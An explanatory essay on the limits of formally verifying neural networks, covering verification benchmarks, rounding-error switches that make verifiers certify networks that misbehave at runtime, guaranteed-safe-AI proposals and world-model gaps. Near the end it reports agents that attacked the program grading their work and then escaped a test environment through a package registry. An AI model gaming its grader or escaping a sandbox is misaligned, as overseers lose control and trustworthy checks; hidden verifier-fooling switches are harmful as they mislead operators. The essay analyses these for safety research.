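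Proofs are scarce even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but had a proof of the correct answer under every change of up to 8/255 for only 35% of the images. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

Most properties in the competition concern robustness to small changes like these. Others require an output to rise when a certain input rises, or a controller to keep a simple machine within safe limits. In one benchmark, the proof must cover every possible state of the machine, but two to six numbers are enough to describe a state.

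The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to a safety claim about a chatbot. Part of it concerns recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier tries to prove that this small network gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains a question and rewordings of it. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

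A language model with a hundred billion weights has about 700 times as many as VGG-16. Faster verifiers may close some of that gap, but somebody would still have to write down the property to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of "does not deceive the user" that a verifier could apply to a list of weights. Better infrastructure doesn't supply that definition. *TorchLean* (2026) represents neural networks in Lean and checks certificates about them, but describes verifying the full pipeline as still hard.

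### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Single precision, a common number format, rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in the same format.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use rounding to find inputs that violate a verifier's claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid switches inside networks. To see how such a switch might work, suppose a network contains the sum above, behaves well if the result is 1 and swaps its answers if the result is 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic will find only the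 good behaviour, but on a computer that uses single precision, the network will swap its answers on almost every input.

Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested with networks that detect the precision or the order of the calculation. Making the verifier calculate exactly doesn't solve this, because its proof then applies to a network computed in exact arithmetic, which nobody runs. For the same reason, Imarabou's careful arithmetic doesn't help. The order of additions can even vary from run to run, since graphics processors carry out many of them in parallel.

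For an honestly built network, the differences are usually tiny and matter only when two possible answers are nearly tied. The attack also requires someone who can alter the network and knows how the operator will run it, but an AI developer with something to hide would meet both conditions. More layers of proof checking would not reveal the problem, because the proof is correct. The remedy is to include the computer's arithmetic in the mathematical model, for instance by running the network with whole-number steps whose rounding errors have a known limit.

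The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Under its earlier rules, a counterexample could break the constraints slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers run it on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on which version is used.

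### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs about much more capable systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI so that it provably meets human requirements. Programs would carry proofs, as in Necula and Lee's scheme, and hardware would operate only under formally stated conditions. Their answer to the regress was that an AI of any ability can search for the proof, because a simple program that people trust will check it. They considered this approach the only route to guaranteed control, since even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

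They hoped to avoid verifying large neural networks directly by having AI tools work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to reason about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among its research directions and gives an example of its limits. A physicist who discovered a way to steer rockets could usually write a program for it, but not for how they recognise their mother. Much of what makes neural networks useful is closer to this kind of recognition.

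*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets out a broader framework. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

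The guarantee has to be quantitative but can be weaker than a full proof, such as a limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should be conservative, allowing for more than could actually happen.

Suppose an AI system fills a 1,000-litre tank and orders the inlet valve to shut when the tank holds 800 litres. In the world model, the inflow is at most 15 litres per second and the valve takes at most 10 seconds to close. At most 150 more litres can then enter, so the tank never holds more than 950. The proof relies on these upper limits rather than an exact prediction of the flow, so it still applies if the pump normally delivers only 10 litres per second.

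The framework has since attracted some support. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines led by Dalrymple. The Singapore Consensus includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but says that sound world models are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct them when they no longer fit. It cites earlier work in which agents learned models with a measurable error. The proposal is still mainly a research agenda. An agent may also discover that its model is wrong only after an accident that the proof was supposed to rule out.

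### When the model of the world is wrong

If dirt keeps the tank's valve open for 30 seconds, 300 litres will enter at the pump's normal rate and the tank will overflow, even though every step of the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson makes this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Fetzer had earlier made a similar point about computers. Dickson thinks models will match the world too poorly to prove safety against the dangers people worry about most, such as an AI that helps to create a pathogen. Nobody can model a human body in enough detail to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or measure the body's starting state precisely enough to use such a model.

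*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mainly replies that the world model does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The tank proof, for example, needs no theory of the weather. Designers can also often choose a claim that is easier to model. Proving that a molecule is harmless may be hopeless, but a laboratory could try to prove that its DNA-printing machine makes only sequences from an approved list. The model would then have to describe a machine instead of a human body. Somebody could still tamper with the machine, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

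This reply is convincing for machines with a narrow job, but much less so for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because such an assistant affects the world mostly through what people do after reading its answers. A cautious model of human behavior would have to include almost any reaction, so hardly any answer could be proved safe. Excluding unlikely reactions would allow more answers to be proved safe, but somebody would have to justify excluding them.

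Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce, and they have largely been right, since AI systems now write long Lean proofs of difficult theorems. This weakens the objection that proving so much would take too much work. It doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because a better prover can prove theorems about a bad model as easily as about a good one. AI systems can also help write world models and look for gaps in them, but the kernel can't check whether a model matches the world, so people have to do that.

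### Four places where the risk remains

Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains after somebody has proved a system safe: the checker, the theory in which the proof is written, the mathematical definitions, and the fit between the model and the deployed system.

| Where the risk remains | Example of a failure | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | The library that gave two verifiers the same wrong limits | Certificates, small checkers, independent checkers |
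| Theory | None known in a standard logic | Long use, or a consistency proof in a stronger theory |
| Definitions | A box that leaves out some ways of asking whether one is talking to a robot | People who read the specification and test it |
| Fit between model and world | A proof about exact numbers for a program that rounds | Cautious models, measurements, inspection of the real system |

Verifying the checker leads to a regress of verifiers, and proving the theory consistent leads to a similar regress of consistency proofs. The checker's soundness and the theory's consistency are both Π₁ claims, so a single counterexample would refute either one. People can choose a reasonable place to stop in both regresses.

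A second kernel can't check the definitions or the fit with the world, such as whether "safe" means what people wanted or whether the valve sticks. People who judge these things can make mistakes, so in a loose sense they need verifiers too. Adding more reviewers helps, but even a reviewer who never made a logical mistake could fail to think of the dirt in the valve, because the difficulty is lack of knowledge about the world.

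Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the checker accepted a bad proof, a 1 in 50 chance that the specification omits something important, and a 1 in 20 chance that the world model omits something important. If these are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 7%. A perfect checker would lower this by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The true figures are unknown, but the errors found in verified software suggest that the checker is also the least likely of the three to fail in practice, since kernel bugs caused none of those errors.

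This comparison assumes that nobody is attacking the checker. If an AI system gains from getting a proof accepted and can search for kernel bugs, the figure of 1 in 10,000 is far too low. The checker then deserves as much attention as the specification.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 involved both kinds of weakness. According to Kang and Kim, the agents first attacked the program that graded their work. A grader has the same role as a proof checker, so this supports the worry about AI systems that exploit their verifiers. The agents then escaped through the package registry, which supplies software to programs inside the environment. The environment's testers had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' model would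 have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

A sandbox is one of the more promising subjects for a safety proof. Its designers have to show that every route out passes through a monitor and that the monitor blocks whatever the rules forbid. They don't have to define honesty or predict an AI system's goals. If there are only a few routes, people can list them, prove the monitor correct for each, and then search the real machine for any they missed. Removing unnecessary services leaves fewer routes to prove safe and makes the list less likely to be wrong.
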